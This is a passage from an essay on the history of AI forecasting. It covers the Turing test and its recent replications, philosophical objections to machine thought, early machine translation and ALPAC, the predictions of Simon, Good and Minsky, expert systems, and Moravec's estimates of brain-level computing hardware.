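| Storage of about 10^9 binary digits | Computers had it in time, but it has not proved enough: the LLaMa model has 405 billion settings, which take about 6,500 times as much at 16 digits each |
| Five minutes of questions | Met in 2025 |
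| An average interrogator is right no more than 70% of the time | Met in 2025 by two of the four systems |
| People say that machines think and nobody contradicts them | Wrong for 2000, and philosophers still dispute it |

The organisers of a 2014 contest in London had already claimed to reach Turing's 70% threshold, saying that a program posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy had fooled a third of its judges. This is weaker evidence, because judges could excuse odd answers from a boy writing in a foreign language. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a much larger game, in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players correctly identified the bot in 60% of the games against bots, but they had less time than Turing allowed and no human answers to compare with the bot's.

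The 70% target was modest, since ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, came within seven percentage points of it. Turing's criterion for a thinking machine was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with a machine as with a man imitating a woman. *Who are you?* also notes that he did not offer the 70% figure as the mark of a thinking machine.

### Repeating the test

Because a five-minute chat in English with American judges might be an easy test for a machine, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish with no time limit. Much less training text exists in Finnish than in English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. The researchers preregistered a prediction that judges would spot the model more often than chance. To limit their influence on its performance, they asked the model, ChatGPT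 5.2, to write the instructions for playing a human.

Thirty-six judges completed games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. At the end 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the forecast failed. Their score, calculated as right answers minus wrong ones divided by the total, was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 95% margin of error runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. Turing's 70% corresponds to 0.40 on this scale, just above that range, so the model narrowly met his target. The sample is too small to show that the judges could do no better than guess.

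The judges went wrong partly because they held outdated beliefs about what machines could not do. In 23 exchanges they treated colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human writer. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in the rest, because the model was usually the one writing colloquially. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, and that the result depends on the judges' knowledge as well as the machine's. The researchers had also told the model how long the human answer was, which removed length as a possible clue.

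Models do not pass every version of the Turing test. Segersven and Henttonen cite a 2025 test by Temtsin and colleagues that a model failed, and an earlier study in which a model knew the facts and slang of rock climbing but could not talk convincingly about fear or training. Spoken conversation also remains harder for machines than typed conversation. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified about 84% of the spoken dialogues between a person and a machine. Turing excluded voice from his game, so this result does not count against his forecast, but it shows how much the typed format helps the machine.

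### Lucas, Taube and Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a theorem in logic proves that the mind is not a machine. In 1931 Kurt Gödel had shown that every consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has a true sentence that it cannot prove. Call the system F and the sentence G. Gödel constructed G so that it is true exactly when F cannot prove it. Lucas reasoned as follows:

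1. A machine that does mathematics amounts to some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot prove G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician's mind is not that machine, and the same argument works against every other machine.

The problem is in the third step. The mathematician can prove that if F is consistent, then G is true, but a system of ordinary strength can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. There may be good grounds for believing this about a simple system, but nobody has shown how a person could know it about a system complicated enough to reproduce their whole mathematical ability.

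People may not be consistent either. The theorem's limit applies only to consistent systems, since an inconsistent one can prove anything, including G. Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes that people correct when they notice them, like faults in an otherwise sound machine. But programmers can also make a machine revise its conclusions when it finds a contradiction. People also have similar limits. Critics offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which other people can see is true but Lucas cannot assert without contradicting himself.

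Turing had answered an earlier form of the argument in 1950. He granted that every machine must fail on some questions, but said nobody had proved that people are free of such limits. He added that someone who finds a question one machine fails on has beaten only that machine, and another machine might answer it.

Lucas's argument implies very little about what machines will be able to do. He argued that a consistent machine will fail to prove a sentence built specially for it. This is true, but such a machine could still become a chess champion, translate well, or win Turing's game, where a player may admit to not knowing. Success at those tasks does not refute Lucas either, since he was arguing about what a mind is.

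In the same year, the American librarian Mortimer Taube used Gödel's theorem in a book against AI. Muehlhauser objects that human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so machines might be too. Taube's argument about translation was more testable. He argued that words in one language do not correspond one to one with words in another, so a translator needs intuition, which he thought a computer could not have. He was right about the correspondence, but gave little reason to deny that a computer could do whatever intuition does for a translator. Computers now routinely produce useful translations of ordinary text. Muehlhauser gave up on the book after a chapter in which Taube seems to argue that machine learning is impossible while admitting that programs had learned to play checkers.

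### Dreyfus on rules and digital computers

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, made a much better case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He was answering researchers such as Simon, who expected machines to match people within a few decades. Most of their programs described a problem in definite symbols and searched through possible steps under explicit rules. Dreyfus argued that people often do something else:

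- A chess player notices that part of the board looks weak before counting out any moves.
- A listener understands an ambiguous sentence in the sense that suits the situation, without listing the other senses.
- Someone solving a problem sees which features matter before trying particular steps.
- People recognise a pattern without checking it against a list of features.

He concluded that the early successes would not extend to these abilities. In later work he added that more rules would not help, because a program would need further rules to tell it when each rule applied. The testable claim is that programs built from explicit rules and search will not reach human skill in language and pattern recognition. This held up well for decades, but less well in chess, one of his main examples, where Deep Blue won using such methods.

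Dreyfus's view of digital computers in general is harder to pin down. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when other passages in the report show that he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the day. Others used the term as narrowly, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, whom Dreyfus cited. Shannon had suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components would perform each function together and no single component would have a simple, describable job.

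AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus's report. According to Muehlhauser, those who did respond often misrepresented it in ways that checking the original would reveal. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long reply in 1968 that accused Dreyfus of misunderstanding the technical work. In 1967 Dreyfus had lost a game to Mac Hack, an MIT chess program, and his opponents enjoyed treating this as a refutation. But he had said that the chess programs of 1965 played badly, and losing to a later program didn't refute that. The loss did show that programs were improving faster than his report might have led readers to expect.

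Writers on the history of AI still disagree about Hubert Dreyfus. Some call him badly informed, and others think he was right on many points but overstated his case and wrote in an unhelpful tone. Muehlhauser expected to side with the first group until he read Dreyfus's report. In 2016 he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He added that he could not know how it would have struck him without fifty years of hindsight.

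Systems that learn from data have since given both sides new evidence. On one reading, they refute Dreyfus, because they run on ordinary digital computers, use context to interpret ambiguous sentences, and recognise patterns without anyone listing the features. Anyone who took his word "impossible" literally and predicted that digital computers would never do these things was wrong.

On the other reading, these advances support Dreyfus, because researchers made them largely by giving up on writing down the rules of language and perception. A neural network's abilities are spread over a huge number of settings, few of which have a function that anyone can describe, much as Shannon had suggested. The model that could not talk convincingly about the fear of climbing also fits Dreyfus's later view that people understand much of the world through their bodies, although one study is weak evidence.

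The second reading represents Dreyfus's argument more fairly, though many of his sentences fit the first better. Turing had already drawn the distinction between the two in his reply about rules of conduct. A learning program follows exact arithmetical rules at every step, but nobody has to write a rule for what it should do in each situation. Dreyfus was right that written rules would not be enough, but this did not imply that a machine that obeys rules at the level of arithmetic would fail too.

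### Understanding and feeling

The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". A test can show whether a machine can write a sonnet that readers take for a person's, but readers cannot tell from the poem whether its writer felt anything.

Turing replied that the only way to be certain a machine thinks would be to be that machine. The same is true of other people, but we follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He suggested questioning the machine about its sonnet, as examiners question a student who may have learnt answers by heart, for example by asking why it chose "a summer's day" and not a spring day. If the machine kept giving good answers, he did not think Jefferson could call the performance an easy trick.

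Such an examination can expose shallow copying, but it is poor evidence of whether a machine has feelings. We have more reason to trust the convention with people, who have brains and bodies like our own. A language model has also learnt from a vast amount of human writing about emotions, so it would probably describe them well whether or not it had any.

Two later philosophers argued that a machine could pass a test of conversation without thinking. In 1980, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rule book, so that people outside the room believe he understands them. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length. Nobody could build it, because there are too many possible conversations, but it would pass the test by looking up answers. Segersven and Henttonen think that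 objections of this kind underrate how much competence a fluent conversation takes. They are probably right, but Searle and Block were asking what thinking requires besides competence.

Descartes would have found this separation of conversation from reason strange, since he took apt conversation as the sign of reason and denied reason to animals because they could not converse. Someone who shares his view of the mind now has to either accept that language models have some reason or stop treating conversation as the sign of it.

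## Forecasts based on the first AI programs, 1954 to 1984

Dreyfus was answering people who had working programs as evidence. From 1954, researchers had programs that did small versions of tasks such as translation, theorem proving and chess, and many of these researchers predicted that programs would do the full tasks within a few years.

### The Georgetown-IBM translation demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations within seconds. Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute, had arranged the project with IBM, and his colleague Paul Garvin had worked out the language rules. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructs the program from accounts by its makers and by reporters.

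The glossary held 250 Russian stems and endings, each with no more than two English equivalents, and the machine translated them using six rules. The simplest rule printed the equivalent in the Russian word's position. Others reversed two neighbouring words, left a word out or added one. The remaining two chose between equivalents, one based on what came next and the other on what came before. For example, *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", and the ending after it determined which one the machine printed. The word *o* can mean "about" or "of". A numbered tag on *o* made the machine check the previous word, and if that was *nauka*, "science", its tag made the machine print "of".

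Most of the sixty or so sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." A minority, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", covered other subjects, and reporters preferred these. None of the sentences contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause. Russian has no words for "the" and "a", so Garvin chose sentences that mostly needed neither in English. Hutchins concludes that a larger glossary would have let the program translate more chemistry sentences of the same patterns. But Garvin had written the entries for the general sentences specially for the occasion.

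Dostert said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. He called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", where the Wright brothers first flew. But he said that in "five, perhaps three, years" computers might well be translating in important fields of several languages. He told reporters that a hundred rules would be enough for 20,000 words, and Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as a hundred.

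Dostert was therefore assuming that if the vocabulary grew eightyfold, the number of rules would grow only about seventeenfold. The demonstration gave him no evidence for this, because he and Garvin had picked the sentences and fitted the rules to them. They could not know how many rules a text written by somebody else would need.

The demonstration did raise money. The Central Intelligence Agency, acting through the National Science Foundation, gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and nearly $1.5 million after that. The new team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it, well before the forecast based on it came due. Other groups started work in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union. According to *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), the field grew worldwide from the equivalent of about three full-time researchers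 in 1952 to between 200 and 250 in 1958.

### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician, became the first person to hold a research post in machine translation, at MIT in 1951. He soon had doubts, and Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he had given up hope of a machine translating literature and was aiming at technical prose. After touring most of the American research groups in 1958, he concluded that early progress had misled researchers. They had solved many problems quickly, but these were the simplest ones, and they wrongly assumed that the few that remained would take little extra work.

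Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, argued from one short example. A boy called John is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." The argument has four steps:

1. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator has to know which.
2. A reader chooses the playpen because a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen and small enough to fit in a playpen.
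3. The text does not mention these sizes, so a program cannot find them there, even if it reads the whole paragraph or the whole book.
4. The program would therefore need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary.

He dismissed the encyclopedia as "utterly chimerical" because people know an unlimited number of facts by inference. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine. He concluded that no "existing or imaginable" program could find the right meaning of "pen".

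Bar-Hillel was right about existing programs, but his conclusion about imaginable ones assumed that somebody would have to write down the facts and the rules of inference. Language models have since learned much of this knowledge from text, and they now have little trouble with sentences like the one about the pen. Bar-Hillel was attacking the mathematician Warren Weaver's 1949 suggestion that enough surrounding words would settle the meaning of any word. They often do, but only for a program that has already learned from a vast number of other sentences, and neither man described such a program.

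Bar-Hillel also argued that the last 20% of the work of translation could take many times as much effort as the first 80%. Suppose a Russian sentence of twenty words has tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that settles sixteen of the words, and leaves three choices for each of the other four, cuts this to 3⁴, or 81. Bar-Hillel called it the "80% fallacy" to conclude from this kind of progress that the job is nearly done.

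In the 1960 appendix, Bar-Hillel ruled out high-quality automatic translation for the foreseeable future. By 1962 he was predicting that machines working alone "will never approach" qualified human translators, even on scientific texts, which he presented as the view of a small but growing minority (Bar-Hillel, 1962). Oettinger (1963), who worked on translation himself, agreed with the main outlines of the critique. The 1960 forecast held for decades, but the 1962 claim that machines would never approach human translators is hard to defend now.

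### The ALPAC report

The American agencies that paid for machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, to judge its prospects. ALPAC (1966) defined machine translation as going from source text to useful target text without human translation or editing. By that definition, it found that nobody had translated general scientific text by machine or was about to. When the Georgetown group tried in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct the output. The corrected translation took slightly longer than ordinary human translation and cost more.

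The committee also had test results from a 1965 study of people who read Russian papers in different English versions. The table shows how much worse they did than with a human translation:

| Subject and version | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw machine output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, output corrected by an editor | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
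| Earth sciences, raw machine output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, output corrected by an editor | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

ALPAC printed four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. A system descended from Georgetown's translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets", and the Air Force's system translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". Both errors are examples of Bar-Hillel's problem, because each word is a possible translation and only someone who knows what biologists study would reject it.

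Dostert's "three to five years" had run out by 1959, and in 1966 ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. The committee thought a sudden success very unlikely but did not rule it out, and it quoted the MIT researcher Victor Yngve, who was sure that fully automatic translation would come some day. ALPAC's forecast was better than Dostert's or Bar-Hillel's "never", because useful translation of general text arrived decades later, with programs that learned from examples.

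ALPAC's report also gave evidence against a more modest forecast by Bar-Hillel. He had thought that centres where editors corrected machine output had a serious chance of becoming commercially practical once a few obstacles were removed. In 1966 the Air Force paid $36 per thousand Russian words for this kind of translation, while outside contractors charged $33 without using a machine. Another government service charged $16 per thousand English words, and experts preferred its translations.

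Hutchins criticises ALPAC for comparing the 1966 samples with the smooth sentences of 1954, because Garvin had designed the 1954 program for a small range of sentences. The criticism is partly unfair, since ALPAC itself called the early sentences "simple, or selected" and "deceptively encouraging". But Hutchins is right that the comparison could not show that translation programs had got worse.

Work on translation in the US shrank after the report but did not stop. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which says that the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. But Nelson (1967), in an article on the report for *Science*, still counted the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the few American institutions with projects.

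### Simon and Newell's ten-year forecasts

Herbert Simon's 1957 chess forecast was one of four in the same talk, which he published with his colleague Allen Newell in 1958. They gave all four a deadline of ten years.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's best evidence for their forecasts was the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with Cliff Shaw. It looked for proofs by working back from the statement it had to prove, and used rules of thumb to avoid trying every step. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics. At the University of Illinois, a computer had composed a string quartet, partly by generating notes at random and keeping those that obeyed rules of counterpoint. Chess programs also existed, but they played badly.

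| Forecast for 1967 | Outcome | Years late |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | Wrong: Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 | 30 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Wrong: in 1996 a program proved a conjecture about Robbins algebras that had been open since the 1930s, though people had posed the question | 29, if proving without discovering is enough |
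| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Wrong: in 1997 an audience took a piece by David Cope's program for genuine Bach, though an audience is not a panel of critics | About 30, on a generous reading |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs or of statements about programs | Wrong: most psychologists still state their theories in words | Has not happened |

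Simon also said in the talk that machines could already think, learn and create. He expected them to handle the same range of problems as the human mind in a "visible future", but gave no date.

Early AI researchers treated chess as a test of machine intelligence in general. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate these in chess as easily as anywhere. If so, a champion chess program would have brought the other abilities within reach. But the results of 1996 and 1997 came from three separate programs that had little in common, and Deep Blue, the chess program, could not write music.

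### Simon's twenty-year claim

In a 1960 essay, Simon claimed that machines would be able to do all human work within twenty years, that is, by 1980. Muehlhauser and *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell 2021) both date the claim correctly. Some writers date it to 1965 because Simon reprinted the essay in his book *The Shape of Automation*.

Simon based his economic forecast, about which tasks firms would automate, on comparative advantage. If a machine does bookkeeping ten times as fast as a person and nursing twice as fast, a hospital with few machines would use them for bookkeeping and employ people as nurses, even though the machines are faster at both. Simon could therefore expect people to keep many jobs and still believe that machines would be able to do all of them.

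Muehlhauser's doubt that Simon meant human-level machine intelligence therefore seems too generous. Simon made the technical claim without exceptions, and his economic argument does not weaken it. He expected people to do less of an organisation's daily work and more of the upkeep of the system that did it. He also expected people to keep manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face service the longest, and that prediction has held up much better than his deadline.

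### Good's moving date

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, expected a sufficiently good machine to design a better one, after which people could hand over all the problems of science. He revised his date several times:

| Year | What Good predicted | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", if anyone builds one within a century | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, so between 1972 and 1989 |
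| 1962 | A machine that sets off an explosive development in science | 1978, at a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity | More probably than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Nobody had built such a machine by 2004, when the last of these ranges ended. Between 1959 and 1970 his central date moved from 1979 to 1994, so the expected wait grew from 20 years to 24. The comparison is rough because he did not predict quite the same thing each time. All four forecasts came from one man, so counting them as independent failures makes the early researchers look more uniformly optimistic than they were.

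In 1962 Good pointed out that evolution took a billion years or more to produce a human baby, and that only the last million were in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts at all. After that, he thought, a baby would cost many times more but need little new insight, and a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. Good saw earlier than most that what animals do easily might be the hard part for a machine. But he allowed only sixteen years for all of it, and did not explain why the lizard-level machine would take so little time.

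### Minsky's statements and the *Life* article

In 1961 Marvin Minsky, then 33, said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016, before this happened, but the statement is almost impossible to refute because he said only that it might happen. In 1967 he pointed to programs that played games, learned to play them, did abstract mathematics and dealt with ordinary language. He was more definite this time, writing that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, so this forecast failed in the 1990s.

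The *Life* article of 1970, which put a machine with average human intelligence three to eight years away, is much weaker evidence of what Minsky thought. Its author, Brad Darrach, was writing about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Apart from Minsky's own denial, there are several reasons to doubt him:

- Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that Darrach described seeing the robot hurry from office to office when the team had never demonstrated anything for him. It was changing computers at the time.
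- Raphael also said that many direct quotations in the article were imaginary or completely out of context.
- Darrach claimed that a robot like Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth. According to a later historian, it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky later said that he had agreed with John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But Muehlhauser found no source earlier than 1977 for McCarthy saying anything similar, and none earlier than 1981 for Minsky endorsing it, so Minsky may have been remembering a later opinion. His 1967 statement was also optimistic, so a short estimate in 1970 would not have been far out of character. It is best to score him on what he published and leave out the *Life* quotation.

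### The first-step fallacy

Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that success on a simple case is the first step on a continuous path to the full capability. Mitchell traces the term to him through Dreyfus, who applied it to researchers who counted any improvement in a program, however trivial, as progress towards AI. She also quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

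Small programs failed to scale up for two main reasons. One was the combinatorial explosion, the multiplication of possibilities as a problem gets longer. Suppose a program that looks for a proof or a plan has ten options at each step and tests a million sequences a second. It can test every five-step sequence in a tenth of a second, but testing every twenty-step sequence would take about three million years. Rules of thumb cut the number of options, but if they leave even three per step, a twenty-step problem still has about 3.5 billion sequences and a forty-step problem has about 12 million trillion. A program can therefore look impressive on short problems but take far too long to solve long ones.

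The other reason was that the programs lacked knowledge of the world. The Georgetown program could work without the fact that biologists study cells and not cages, because its glossary never required a choice between the two words. Designers had usually left most of the world out of a demonstration before they started, and it was hard to notice how much they had left out. Danny Hillis first visited MIT's AI laboratory as a student in 1974, found it growing explosively, and wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. When he joined the laboratory a few years later, the problems looked harder, and he recalled that "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that".

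But a small success is sometimes a first step. Chess programs grew from poor players into a champion largely by searching faster, which extended what they already did. The perceptron, an early neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, is harder to classify. In 1958 the US Navy showed a computer simulation of it learning to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem, and funding for neural networks almost disappeared.

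In 1975, the Navy's expectation for the perceptron would have looked like a plain example of the first-step fallacy. Larger networks with many layers now recognise images and translate languages, so this line of work did lead to machines that talk, see and write, but only about half a century later and after major changes in training methods, data and hardware. The Navy's error in 1958 was to treat a result with left and right cards as evidence that little remained to be done. That result was too small to show whether the method would work on harder problems.

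### Cautious voices

The optimists did not convince everyone. At a panel discussion in 1961, Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him that his picture was static and almost completely false. Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the time, could read print faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. The bet had no deadline, so Minsky could hardly lose it, and Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

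Claude Shannon considered himself slightly more optimistic than Pierce. He accepted that, if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it exactly. But he noted that one machine usually runs much more slowly when it imitates another, and that someone would first have to describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could do. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years in programs that used rules of thumb. He expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve networks in that time unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. He thought machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

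Muehlhauser takes this as evidence that Shannon's expectations were reasonable. Mitchell, however, quotes Shannon as saying in 1961 that he confidently expected something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" to emerge from the laboratory within 10 or 15 years. That forecast had failed by 1976, and it does not fit well with the caution of his 1963 article. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant a machine that moved and sensed like a fictional robot without thinking like a person.

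In his 1960 paper, J. C. R. Licklider predicted a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He allowed about five years to develop this. He was right about how people would use computers. He gave a very wide range for how long the partnership would last, acknowledging that he did not know when machines would outgrow it. Bar-Hillel's plan for editors and machines was a narrower version of the same idea.

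The cautious forecasters had mostly asked what the existing programs could not do. Dreyfus did so at greatest length, and Shannon listed similar weak points (pattern recognition, judgement and insight). Muehlhauser guesses that after a week or so of serious reading in the 1960s, he would have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce than with Simon and Minsky. He admits that he might have adopted the optimists' views if he had mainly talked to them.

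### From the Lighthill report to expert systems

By the early 1970s most researchers had become more cautious. In a 1972 poll, about three quarters of respondents expected human-level machines to take more than twenty years. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave the British government a very negative report on AI's prospects, blaming the combinatorial explosion for much of the disappointment. The government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. American military funding also fell around this time.

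Historians often call this the first "AI winter", but they disagree about how severe it was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, describes the years from about 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept attracting funding. He also says that researchers moved from general problem-solvers to expert programs during the 1970s, partly because general intelligence had proved so hard to achieve.

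An expert system contains rules that its builders have drawn from human specialists, usually in the form "if these conditions hold, do this". The first commercial success was R1, which worked out the parts and layout of computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had a hundred such systems in use and five hundred in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

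These promises were narrow, and some of them were kept. R1 only had to configure computers, so the first-step fallacy did not apply to it. Problems arose when companies expected the same method to work in wider fields. Mitchell explains that expert systems were brittle, meaning they often failed in situations their builders had not foreseen. The specialists who supplied the rules also relied on common sense that they never thought to mention, so the rules did not include it.

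Some people did mix the narrow promise with a much larger one. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened by asking whether researchers were on the threshold of giving computers genuine intelligence, but most of it described how hard it was to build even simple programs, and it warned readers about the first-step fallacy by name. In 1984 the same writer reported promises of a diagnostic system better than any doctor, which he judged to be "years and years away". He also noted that Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank thought expert systems used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. If so, the boom was evidence of cheaper hardware and provided little evidence of how close anyone was to human-level machines.

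Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, was more ambitious. The United States and Britain answered with large programmes of their own. The Japanese project failed by its own standard, because the programs it produced were also brittle and worked only in limited areas. But it was a government plan with a deadline, and few individual researchers published forecasts of human-level machines in those years. Muehlhauser knows of only three between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power rather than on expert systems.

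Some experienced researchers worried about the boom while it was still growing. Patrick Winston of MIT feared that "romantic expectations" would end in disappointment, as they had before. At a panel of senior AI researchers in 1984, the moderator, Drew McDermott, warned of an "AI winter". He asked the audience to imagine, as a worst case, that five years later self-driving vehicles had failed, every start-up had closed and nobody could get funding for anything connected with AI.

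McDermott described a danger without giving it a probability, so his warning cannot have a Brier score. But his timing was good. According to Mitchell, a new AI winter began about five years later, and when she finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

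## Forecasts from trends in computing power and test scores

The few forecasts of human-level machines from the 1970s and 1980s started from an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. The forecasters then extrapolated the falling price of computing to predict when a machine of that power would be affordable.

Trend extrapolation is older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the rate at which coal output doubled. He later extended it to thought itself, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams had figures for coal, but no evidence that thought would follow the same curve. Hardware forecasts have a similar weakness, because forecasters measure computing power but draw conclusions about intelligence.

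### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known hardware forecasts. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, measured computing in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and reasoned as follows:

1. The retina checks about a million points of an image for edges and movement, ten times a second.
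2. A computer vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS.
4. At the rate computers were improving, machines of that power would be cheap in the 2020s.

The retina was a sensible place to start because engineers had already written programs that did part of its job, so Moravec didn't have to guess how many instructions a nerve signal was worth. He still had to assume that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina.

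Anders Sandberg questioned Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He preferred to count neurons, and said the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too low, but his own numbers imply that it was 10 to 100 times too high. Sandberg then tried counting the signals that pass between groups of neurons, which gave 10 billion MIPS. His two estimates differ by a factor of at least 1,000.

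An error of that size, a factor of 1,000, would delay the date by only ten years if computers doubled in power every year. The doubling time matters more. By Moravec's account, a typical AI program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS, so reaching 100 million MIPS would take between seventeen and eighteen doublings. Programs would reach that level in about 2016 if power doubled every year, in about 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months, and in about 2033 if it doubled every two years. Computers had improved at each of these rates at some time since the Second World War.

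Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each, so he rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply one thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took Kasparov's close match with Deep Blue as support for the estimate. This argument is circular, because nobody had measured what fraction Kasparov could apply. If the estimate had been ten times higher, Moravec could have found one three-hundredth just as plausible.

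### How Moravec's dates changed and how they turned out

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, traces how his forecasts changed over about twenty-five years:

| Forecast made | Operations per second needed | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, in about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, in about twenty years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories |
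| 1988 | 10^13 | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | Home computers before 2030 |

The 1988 row follows the wording of Moravec's book *Mind Children*. In 2004 he remembered the price as $10,000 and the date as about 2020 or 2030. In 1978, his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* still allowed only ten years for closing the gap between computers and brains. The 1970s forecasts depended on a huge project that nobody funded, so they did not fail in the way Simon's did.

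The 1988 hardware forecasts came true early. Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than ten trillion operations a second, several years before 2010. Graphics cards costing less than $1,000 reached the same speed by 2017, although a card is not a whole computer. Grace (2015) found hardware prices roughly consistent with Moravec's 1997 graph, with a billion operations a second priced at about $3, compared with about $1 on the graph.

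Engineers who predicted the end of this trend did worse. According to Moravec, many experienced engineers warned in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were about 3 micrometres across, that chips were close to their limits. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, at about 0.1 micrometres. The engineers identified real problems but underestimated how many solutions already existed in laboratories. Moravec was also wrong about some of the solutions. He thought components based on quantum interference would probably start to enter ordinary chips within about ten years, but they did not.

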